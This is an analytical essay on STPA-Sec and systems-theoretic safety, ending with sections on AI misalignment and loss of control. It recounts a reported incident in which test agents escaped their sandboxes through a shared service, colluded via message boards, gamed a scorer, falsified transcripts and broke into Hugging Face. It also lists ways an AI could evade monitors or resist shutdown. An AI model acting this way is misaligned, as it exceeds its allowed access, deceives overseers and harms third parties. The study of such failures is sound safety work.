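Firms that lobby against a safety rule still want to avoid the accident it is meant to prevent, whereas a saboteur wants the accident. Even if somebody deliberately let the water into the tank at Bhopal, as Union Carbide's lawyers argued, the refrigeration would have slowed the reaction if it had been running. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) used this kind of reasoning to build STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to attacks. Analysts using it ask what allowed the system to enter a vulnerable state before asking who might attack it.

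### The argument, premise by premise

The first three steps of STPA-Sec are the same as in STPA. The methods differ only in the last step, when analysts work out why a controller might take an unsafe action and STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes. In the train-door scenario, wheels sliding on wet rails produced a false speed of zero. STPA-Sec adds a scenario in which an attacker makes the controller receive the same false speed. In both cases, a second measurement that does not depend on the wheels could correct the false speed.

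The argument for working in this order has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A loss is equally unacceptable whether or not somebody intended it.
2. A safety constraint describes which states the system must stay out of, not how it might get into them, so the same constraint covers accidents and attacks.
3. A control that enforces the constraint works whatever the cause of the threat.
4. Designers know their own system and can change it, but they know little about who might attack it and have little control over them.
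5. Therefore, analysts should start from the losses and the weaknesses that allow them, and bring in attackers at the end.

Leveson's example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The constraint was that the centrifuges must never exceed a maximum speed. In their controller's process model, they were spinning more slowly than they were, so it issued a command to speed them up. A broken sensor or a programming error could have led to the same command. Leveson suggests a mechanical limiter, or a speed gauge that does not rely on the computer. Either would help against both accidents and attacks.

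Premise 4 is a good practical point. A security team that begins with a list of attackers has to guess their motives and skills, and may prepare for the wrong ones. Removing a weakness instead also stops attackers the team never thought of. The argument is that analysts should consider intent late, not that intent never matters.

The difficulty is premise 3. It is true by definition if "enforces" means "enforces against everything", but in practice engineers choose controls that are good enough against the causes they expect. For example, wet rails cannot affect the train's second speed measurement, but an attacker who can falsify one measurement may be able to falsify the other.

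### Rare states on demand

The alarm rule in the imaginary batch reactor caused a hazard in only 1 batch in 5,000, because the hazard occurred only if the alarm came at the wrong moment. Someone who could choose when the alarm came could cause the hazard in every batch. The constraint and the flaw would be the same, but an engineer who had ranked the flaw by its frequency would have ranked it far too low.

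Peter Ladkin gives an example from electrical safety in *The Notion of Security Risk*. A safety analysis may accept the risk from a protective device because it malfunctions only about once a year. But if an intruder can make it malfunction, the owner may repair it and find it broken again the next day. Ladkin traces how the chance of harm changes as people learn about a flaw.

| Who knows what | Chance of harm |
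|---|---|
| Nobody knows of the flaw | The rate at which the dangerous state occurs by itself |
| Somebody knows of the flaw, but not which state is dangerous | The same |
| Somebody knows the dangerous state, but not how to cause it | The same, though it may change quickly |
| A way to cause it exists | Far higher, and dependent on who has the motive and the access |
| The means to cause it are already inside the system | Dependent only on somebody's decision and ability to use them |

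Ladkin concludes that engineers should not speak of probability in the last two rows, because an attacker may act for reasons that no engineering concept covers, such as a quarrel with a lover. He would instead rate a flaw by how severe the harm could be and how many obstacles an attacker still faces.

The likelihood of deliberate harm can sometimes be estimated from past events. A shopkeeper, for example, can estimate next year's burglaries from previous years. But that estimate can suddenly go out of date if a new method of burglary spreads, even though nothing about the shop has changed. The spread of new information is unlikely to cause a similar jump in a pump's failure rate.

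Leveson's method handles this better than probabilistic risk assessment does. She already assumes the worst outside conditions when she defines hazards, and an attacker may be able to bring those conditions about. An STPA team would therefore list the alarm rule without asking how often alarms occur. But to decide which scenarios to deal with first, the team still needs some idea of which ones an attacker would want to cause and would be able to cause.

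### Defences that fail together

Attackers also undermine the calculation behind redundancy, which is that two independent relief valves will rarely fail together. An attacker who can tell when the valves are out of order can wait until neither works, without having caused either fault. A second identical valve is reasonable protection against wear, but it adds much less against an attacker who knows how the first one works, because if he can disable one, he can probably disable both. Engineers can reduce these problems by using two different kinds of valve and by keeping their condition secret.

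### What a clean record is worth

Feedback is also worth less when somebody chooses what it contains. As an illustration, imagine a driver who speeds on 1% of trips, at random. The police check the driver's speed on 300 trips, also chosen at random. The chance of catching the driver at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A second driver speeds only when nobody is watching. The police will never catch this driver, whether they make 300 checks or 300,000.

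Suppose the police do not know which kind of driver they are dealing with. The table starts from invented probabilities and shows how 300 clean checks should change their opinion.

| Driver | Probability before the checks | Chance of 300 clean checks | Probability after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speeds | 90% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Speeds on 1% of trips at random | 9% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Speeds only when unwatched | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

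The clean record almost rules out that the driver speeds at random, but it makes it slightly more likely that the driver speeds and watches for the police. STAMP's remedies assume that the people being controlled do not deliberately give misleading feedback, and more feedback of the same kind is useless for a driver who watches for the police.

Checks that the driver cannot recognise would help. If he fails to notice one check in ten, and speeds on 1% of the trips he thinks are unchecked, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching him. The police would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. They would do better to spend the money on hiding checks than on adding more.

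A clean record is also weaker evidence of security than of safety, because many security losses go undetected. Menon and Vidalis point out that a security breach can continue without anyone detecting it, while people usually notice an accident immediately. The manager of a chemical plant would know if it had exploded, but might not know if someone had been copying its files. This also limits CAST, because investigators can analyse only the losses they know about.

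### The disturbance as an opponent

Control theorists can make intent irrelevant by planning for the worst case. In *robust control*, engineers design a controller that works against every disturbance within some limit. They can do this by treating the problem as a *differential game*, a contest between two players who act continuously over time. One player is the controller, and the other is the disturbance, which engineers model as an opponent trying to push the system into an unsafe state.

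The tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, uses the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft is the controller and the other is the opponent. The engineers work backwards from the states in which the aircraft are already too close, to find every earlier state from which the opponent could bring this about despite the best possible flying. Bansal and colleagues call the result the effective unsafe set. A state outside it is safe in the following sense:

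for every strategy of the opponent, there is a course of action for the controller that keeps the system out of the unsafe states.

The opponent's strategy can respond instantly to whatever the controller does, but it cannot depend on what the controller will do later. Gusts of wind do not respond to pilots, but Bansal and colleagues explain that the assumption is still the right one for them, because whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for it. The guarantee therefore covers both accidental and deliberate disturbances.

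In a simpler example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one behind the other. The driver behind reacts instantly and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so she stops in 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. If the car in front can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, it stops in no less than 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres. A gap of more than 19 metres guarantees that she can stop in time, whether the driver in front brakes for a dog or to cause a crash. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the general version of this calculation, in which every state has a value equal to its worst-case margin of safety. Here, a gap of 25 metres gives a margin of about 6 metres. If the margin is zero or less, the opponent can force the system into an unsafe state.

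### Why the opponent needs a limit

The 19 metres depend on the assumption that the car in front cannot brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. The table shows the gap needed under other assumptions.

| What the car in front can do | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake at up to 6 metres per second squared | 0 metres |
| Brake at up to 8 | 19 metres |
| Brake at up to 12 | 38 metres |
| Stop instantly | 75 metres |
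| Reverse at any speed | No gap is enough |

The method is useful only if it assumes a limit on what the opponent can do, because otherwise no state is safe. If that limit allows the opponent too much, the resulting controller is safe but hardly usable, like a driver who always keeps 75 metres back in heavy traffic.

Engineers can assume a limit on the disturbance at each moment or on its total effort over time. A limit at each moment allows the opponent to push at full strength forever, which is too pessimistic if real disturbances are strong but brief. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) develops the limit on total effort for robots. The method calculates how much effort a disturbance would need to cause a collision, and lets the robot carry on with its task while that figure is above the assumed total. In a simulation with short, strong disturbances, controllers based on a limit at each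 moment had collisions because the disturbances exceeded that limit. The controller based on total effort had none, but its guarantee would also have lapsed if the disturbances had exceeded the assumed total.

H-infinity control, another form of robust control, needs no such limit, but it guarantees only that the effect of a disturbance stays in proportion to its energy. A large enough disturbance can therefore still do any amount of damage. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) uses an H-infinity game to get good performance and adds a barrier condition to keep the system safe. That condition relies on a bound on the errors in the model.

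Engineers can take the limit for wind or brakes from records or physics, but they have to estimate what an attacker can do, and according to premise 4 they lack that kind of knowledge. The method also usually assumes that the controller knows the true state of the system. So and colleagues treat errors in that knowledge as a separate problem. In their mathematics, the opponent can push the robot but can't give it false information, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack like Stuxnet, in which the controller had a false value for the speed.

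Designers can also impose the limit themselves. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026), the latter a co-author of STPA-Sec, used ideas from STPA to plan an AI data centre that could withstand attack by a nation state. They began with goals and losses, then removed every process step and feature that the centre could do without. Their design has fixed software and no networking, restricts what can physically enter the building, and keeps few people on site. Skill at breaking into networks is little use against a building with no network connection. This is premise 4 at its best, since the designers changed what they controlled. But they also specified the kind of attacker at the outset, with good reason, since few owners would give up networking to keep out a petty thief.

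### What practitioners found missing

Other engineers soon adopted STPA-Sec and began to modify it. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations found in analysing a hybrid vehicle's battery system. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017) made STPA-Sec part of a larger framework. According to SERC's *Methods to Evaluate Cost/Technical Risk and Opportunity Decisions for Security Assurance*, that framework now combines the views of mission owners, engineers, and *red teams*, groups that take the attacker's side.

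*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for overlooking the theft of information. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) report evidence for this criticism in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*. They analysed a three-metre model of an autonomous ship with STPA and STPA-Sec, then tried adding five established methods for finding security threats. One of these, a diagram of how data moves around the ship, revealed five more threats, mostly places where the ship sent data without encryption. The other four methods revealed two, one, one and none.

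The analysis can miss an eavesdropper, even though Leveson's definition of a loss includes a leak of sensitive information. The control structure shows who sends commands and feedback to whom, but not who else might be reading them. The search for unsafe control actions may not reveal an eavesdropper either, because he need not change any command.

Torkildson and colleagues also found more risks to the ship's safety when they analysed security first, the opposite of the usual order. This evidence is weaker because they studied one ship and had already analysed it once. They might have found more risks the second time in any order.

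*SAFE and Secure* keeps more of the original argument. Its method separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so a false reading gets the same entry whether a fault or an attacker produced it. Analysts can work out the consequences once for both. This is a sensible use of premise 2, because the consequences of a single false reading do not depend on intent, although intent does affect when and how often such readings occur.

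### The wargame

The most direct test of STPA-Sec against an opponent comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a contest between two teams over a system in which one person supervises a swarm of drones guarding a military base. AI components recognise objects in the drones' images and turn the operator's wishes into commands. The blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The red team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to design attacks.

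Both teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards, as we would expect given the argument from premises 1 and 2. Walsh and colleagues say that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, and they explain the overlap by noting that hazards do not depend on how engineers build the system. But the blue team missed one hazard that the red team found, a drone that nobody can control. Such a drone is dangerous even without an attacker, so taking the attacker's side improved the safety analysis as well.

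The blue team ranked death and injury first among the losses and the loss of sensitive information last, while the red team ranked the loss of sensitive information first and death and injury third. Someone who knew only the blue team's ranking would have expected the wrong attacks.

The red team came up with 21 attacks, and Walsh and colleagues judged 20 of them relevant. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. These figures do not show that STPA-Sec is worse than starting from a list of attackers, because no second blue team started from such a list. Walsh and colleagues also concluded that at least one attack would need a practical test before its result was certain.

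Adding a red team implies that the defenders' analysis is incomplete without somebody who wants the loss. It also brings intent into the procedure earlier. In STPA-Sec, attackers enter in the last step, but the red team began by choosing which losses the attacker would want to cause. Walsh and colleagues still conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, and that it led the red team to consider the whole system, whereas such teams often concentrate on the AI component.

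Even a wargame gives the attacker less freedom than a real attacker has if it ends after one round. Once the blue team has fixed the flaws behind the successful attacks, a real opponent can study the new defences and try again. A hazard such as wet rails does not adapt in this way when a railway fits better brakes.

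## AI systems as controlled components

Unlike the red team in a wargame, which attacks from outside the system, an AI system can work against its controllers from inside the control structure, even if nobody intended it to. Engineers choose a thermostat's goal, but they do not write down the goals of a modern AI model. They train it, for example by rewarding outputs that pass a test, and the trained model may pursue ends they did not want, which researchers call *misalignment*. This matters most for *AI agents*, which carry out long tasks by running programs, writing code and using other tools, often with nobody checking each step.

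Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to AI in 2024. In 2025, Mylius used it to analyse how a developer might lose control of an AI coding agent, and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods miss.

### Misalignment inside the control loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how people might lose control of a system that contains an advanced AI. It places the AI in the controlled process, where the reactor was in the earlier example, and makes the controller human, such as the staff of a company that runs an AI service. The staff can change the AI's instructions, bring in another AI to manage it, or shut it down. For each part of the control loop, the paper lists ways the AI could stop that part from working. Analysts can use the list as prompts in the last step of STPA.

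Unintended goals appear in two parts of the loop.

| Part of the loop | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Controller's process model | Training rewarded something slightly different from what the staff think it rewarded, and their tests cannot tell the two apart |
| Controller's process model | The AI learned to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and its behaviour in tests does not reveal this |
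| Controller's process model | The AI recognises tests and behaves well only while it is being tested |
| Controlled process | The AI ranks its goals in a different order from the one the staff intended, and ignores commands that do not fit |
| Controlled process | The AI has other goals, and obeys only the commands that do not interfere with them |
| Controlled process | The AI understands the system's purpose better than the staff do, and refuses a command that would cause a hazard |

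In the last row, the AI is disobedient but safe, like the operators Leveson describes who prevented accidents by ignoring a bad procedure. Staff who see only that the AI has refused a command may not be able to tell which of the last three rows applies.

Barrett and colleagues put the AI with other goals under the controlled process in their text, but a sample entry in one of their tables classifies the same scenario as a failure of the controller's process model. Both classifications are defensible, but they suggest different repairs. If the process model is corrected, the staff will know that the AI ignores shutdown commands, but the AI will still ignore them. Engineers can replace a valve that sticks, but an AI with other goals might resist being replaced, so the staff need a control action that works without its cooperation, or a way to change its goals.

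Barrett and colleagues do not try to provide the second of these. They state that their framework does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. They also leave out training, groups of AI agents that work together, and the managers and regulators above the immediate controller. They tried the framework on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found that many of their prompts applied. This suggests that analysts can use the prompts, but not that the prompts would help them find more.

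### The chief executive and the superintelligence

Barrett and colleagues chose STPA partly because it already covers people, who, like AI systems, can be hard to understand, aware of their situation and deceptive. They add that engineers have applied it to systems in which a weaker intelligence, such as a chief executive, controls a "super-intelligence", meaning an organisation of thousands of people. If a chief executive can control a company that knows and does far more than she could alone, perhaps people can control an AI more capable than they are.

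A controller does not need to match the process it controls. The head of an oil company can manage with a much rougher model of a refinery than the refinery's manager has. But when engineers apply STPA to a company, they show only that they can describe its control structure, not that the chief executive is in control. Many of the organisations that Leveson analysed were not keeping their hazards under control.

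Chief executives also have an advantage that the comparison hides. A company's employees have different interests, and any of them can report the others. Suppose that 1,000 employees know about a fraud, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose that the 1,000 employees are copies of one AI model, which all make the same choice. If that choice has a 1% chance of being to report the fraud, the chance that nobody does is 99%. Real copies given different tasks would not behave identically, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. But a controller who relies on some of the copies to report the others needs to know how independent they are.

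Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ in kind from people in its speed, how hard it pushes towards a goal, and how far it can scale up deception. They also say that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge from controlling an organisation. Given these concessions, the comparison with people and organisations shows that STPA can describe a controller weaker than the process it controls, but not that such a controller can succeed.

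They also consider whether a control structure is worth drawing if nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. They reply that drawing one may help designers see that the system is uncontrollable and should not be built.

The reply is reasonable when the analysis finds a flaw. The logical check on the train door exposed a conflict before anyone had built the train, and an analysis of an AI system could similarly show that every way of shutting it down depends on its cooperation. A finding that the controls look adequate is much less informative, because it relies on assumptions about what the AI can do. Barrett and colleagues themselves list underestimating an AI's abilities as a way to lose control of it, and the analysis could falsely reassure designers who make this mistake.

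The reply also goes beyond the framework's stated purpose. Barrett and colleagues write that the framework is not meant to answer whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems. They leave open whether it applies to superintelligent AI and note that there can be no evidence on this yet.

### A coding agent inside its developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. Fillingham also worked on the earlier study, so the two papers are not fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues based their description of the company on laws and on documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and do not claim that any real company works exactly this way. They assumed that their generic developer already monitors its agents, restricts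 their access and has people review their code. In their definition, a developer has lost control when its staff can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They used three methods:

- STPA, with a control structure in which a safety team and the software engineers control the agent, and the agent controls the company's code. The agent is therefore a controller as well as a controlled process.
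- STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for gaps in a system that exists only as a general description. They applied it to a description they had compiled from companies' safety frameworks and from regulations.
- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which comes from Hollnagel, the critic of Leveson's approach. Analysts use it to ask how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm when nothing has failed.

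The STPA analysis found that the safety team might stop an agent only after it had already done something harmful. The warning might be stuck in a queue, or the team might receive it promptly and then lose time getting a decision approved. In both cases the command to stop is correct and the equipment works. Suppose an agent makes a change every 20 seconds, monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, and staff take another 30 minutes to decide what to do. The agent will have made 180 changes by the time they stop it. If the company halves the monitoring time but leaves the decision procedure alone, the agent will still have made 135.

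The STECA analysis found that the published documents describe four control actions without naming who carries them out: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting an AI system. The documents name someone who can authorise wider use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but found that outsiders cannot check this, even where the law requires the work.

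The FRAM analysis showed how good safeguards could weaken over time. One team sets the policies for the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring system. If that team gradually relaxes its rules because people are busy and nothing has gone wrong, all four sets of safeguards weaken together. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code before they read the code, and then look for what the explanation led them to expect.

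All of these patterns can occur without any intent on the agent's part. Carlucci and colleagues state that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, "not from deliberate optimisation against the controls". An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. A reviewer who trusts explanations too readily is a weakness even if the agent writes them honestly, but an agent that noticed this trust could write explanations to exploit it.

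The STPA and STECA findings do not depend on the same assumption, because a command can be late whatever the agent's goals are. But they are a list of things to check. Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, and did not estimate how likely any of them were.

### Two views of misalignment

One could treat misalignment as another case of inadequate control. The developer did not enforce a constraint on the AI's behaviour, the developer's staff had a wrong process model, and the feedback that would have corrected that model was missing or late. STAMP already covers people and firms with their own goals, and on this view an AI agent is another such component. The usual remedies should then work: independent measurements, faster feedback, and a named person with authority to stop the process.

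The opposing view is that misalignment breaks the assumptions behind these remedies. The remedies assume that the controlled parts conflict with safety only as a side effect, and that they do not mislead their controllers, reshape them, or change faster than the controllers can learn. An AI agent with general abilities might be able to act on every level of the hierarchy meant to control it, whether on someone's instructions or in pursuit of its own goals.

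| Level | What an AI system could do to it |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers and the public | Spread propaganda or influence political decisions |
| Regulators and courts | Lobby, or supply legal arguments for weaker oversight |
| The developer's research | Sabotage it, or take over so much of the work that few people are left to notice and report problems |
| The monitoring system | Falsify logs, or run copies of itself where nobody is monitoring |
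| Users | Deceive or threaten them |

People have done most of these things too. Shipping companies influenced their legislators, and the Walkerton operators falsified their logs. But a single kind of component, an AI agent, might do all of them, and success at one level could help it at the next. An agent that falsifies its logs may earn more trust and access, which it can use to weaken the monitoring further. People would then lose control gradually, over a series of breaches.

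This argument is compatible with STAMP. The table lists the controllers in a safety control structure, and an analyst can use it to decide which to protect. The two views disagree about whether remedies designed for accidents and drift would still work on a component that responds to those remedies.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

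OpenAI's technical report describes the company's controls and its response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation. OpenAI agreed seven questions with the investigators, set the dates they could cover, and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

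The safety constraint was that the agents must not reach the internet or one another. OpenAI ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and blocked direct connections to the outside. But the agents needed to install software, and they all got it through one shared service. They could use this service to leave each other messages, and they could reach the internet by exploiting flaws in it. The ban on direct connections was a derived constraint, like the one on the reactor's water valve. The system could satisfy it and still violate the safety constraint.

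OpenAI's staff had several chances to correct their process model. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The table draws on OpenAI's report to compare what its staff knew or decided with what the agents were doing.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided | What the agents were doing |
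|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | They had been leaving each other messages for two weeks |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a message board, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test | They had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders repaired the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the message board existed | They reached the internet again on 8 July |
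| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether a break-in there had affected OpenAI's data | They had carried out that break-in between 11 and 13 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face | They had gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems |

### What the agents were pursuing

METR studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. When METR writes that an agent believed or wanted something, its evidence is this reasoning and what the agent did next.

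METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Early accounts instead described the agents as looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

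They were often right. The test's creators did not mean to include impossible tasks, but they estimate, according to METR, that about 30 to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other, since (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

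The agents also had a wrong model of the scorer. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

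In STAMP's terms, the agents were also controllers, the scorer was the process they were trying to control, and their false belief about it helped cause the break-in. With a correct belief, they would not have broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have received false feedback in the form of high scores on tasks the models had not solved. A more accurate process model therefore makes an AI agent safer only if the agent's goals are acceptable.

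A wish for a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents tended to act alike rather than independently. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they expected the board's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

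### The case for inadequate control

Much of the incident fits the view that misalignment is a problem of inadequate control. Some staff had seen the message board by late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board. NASA had the same problem with the O-rings before the *Challenger* launch.

Carlucci and colleagues' findings also fit the incident, although they studied coding agents rather than tests. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, so the command was correct but too late. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes specifying who has the authority to pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. This is one of the responsibilities that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the published documents.

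OpenAI had encouraged the behaviour without meaning to. When it reviewed past training, it found cases where a model had earned a reward by getting round the limits of its environment. Such attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A reward is a control action, and here OpenAI gave it when doing so was unsafe. This falls outside Barrett and colleagues' list, which covers only AI systems in operation, but an analyst could draw the same kind of control loop for training.

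Better controls were also available. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack its systems during this test. It also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both claims about its own controls after it knew what to look for.

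### The case for broken premises

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR does not report that harming Hugging Face was a goal in itself, so to that extent the harm was a side effect. But they were instructed to use only one specified flaw in each task and, like the Walkerton operators, they put great effort into getting round the rules they were given.

The premise that AI agents do not mislead their controllers failed more clearly. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples METR found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. These statements may refer to different records,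 but anyone who relies on such logs would need to know which statement applies to the logs they use.

The agents did not, however, seem to try to falsify their written reasoning, although it openly described their plans. METR is not sure why, but suggests they may have learned that they did not need to hide it from a scorer, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there. The agents therefore tampered only with the records they expected the scorer to check. OpenAI's new monitoring depends on agents continuing to record their reasoning honestly. If future agents learn that someone reads their reasoning and acts on it, a clean record may not be good evidence that they behaved well.

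The evidence that the agents reshaped their controllers is weaker. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over parts of the research systems that OpenAI used to run and contain them, and METR could not rule out that they altered some records after that. But neither report describes agents changing OpenAI's policies, its staff's goals or a regulator's behavior, so the incident reached only the lower levels of the hierarchy. The agents had a subtler influence during training, where a model that earned a reward by cheating also affected how training would change it, whether or not it intended to.

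The agents' speed mattered once the attack had begun. They went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, while OpenAI took more than a week to find out. Repairing a known flaw helped only briefly, because the agents found another within days. But their speed does not explain why the early warnings failed to reach the right people. The agents had started using message boards in May, so OpenAI had about two months to learn what they were doing before the attack.

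METR's investigation relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts because they were too long for people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the model that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of the reviewing model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.
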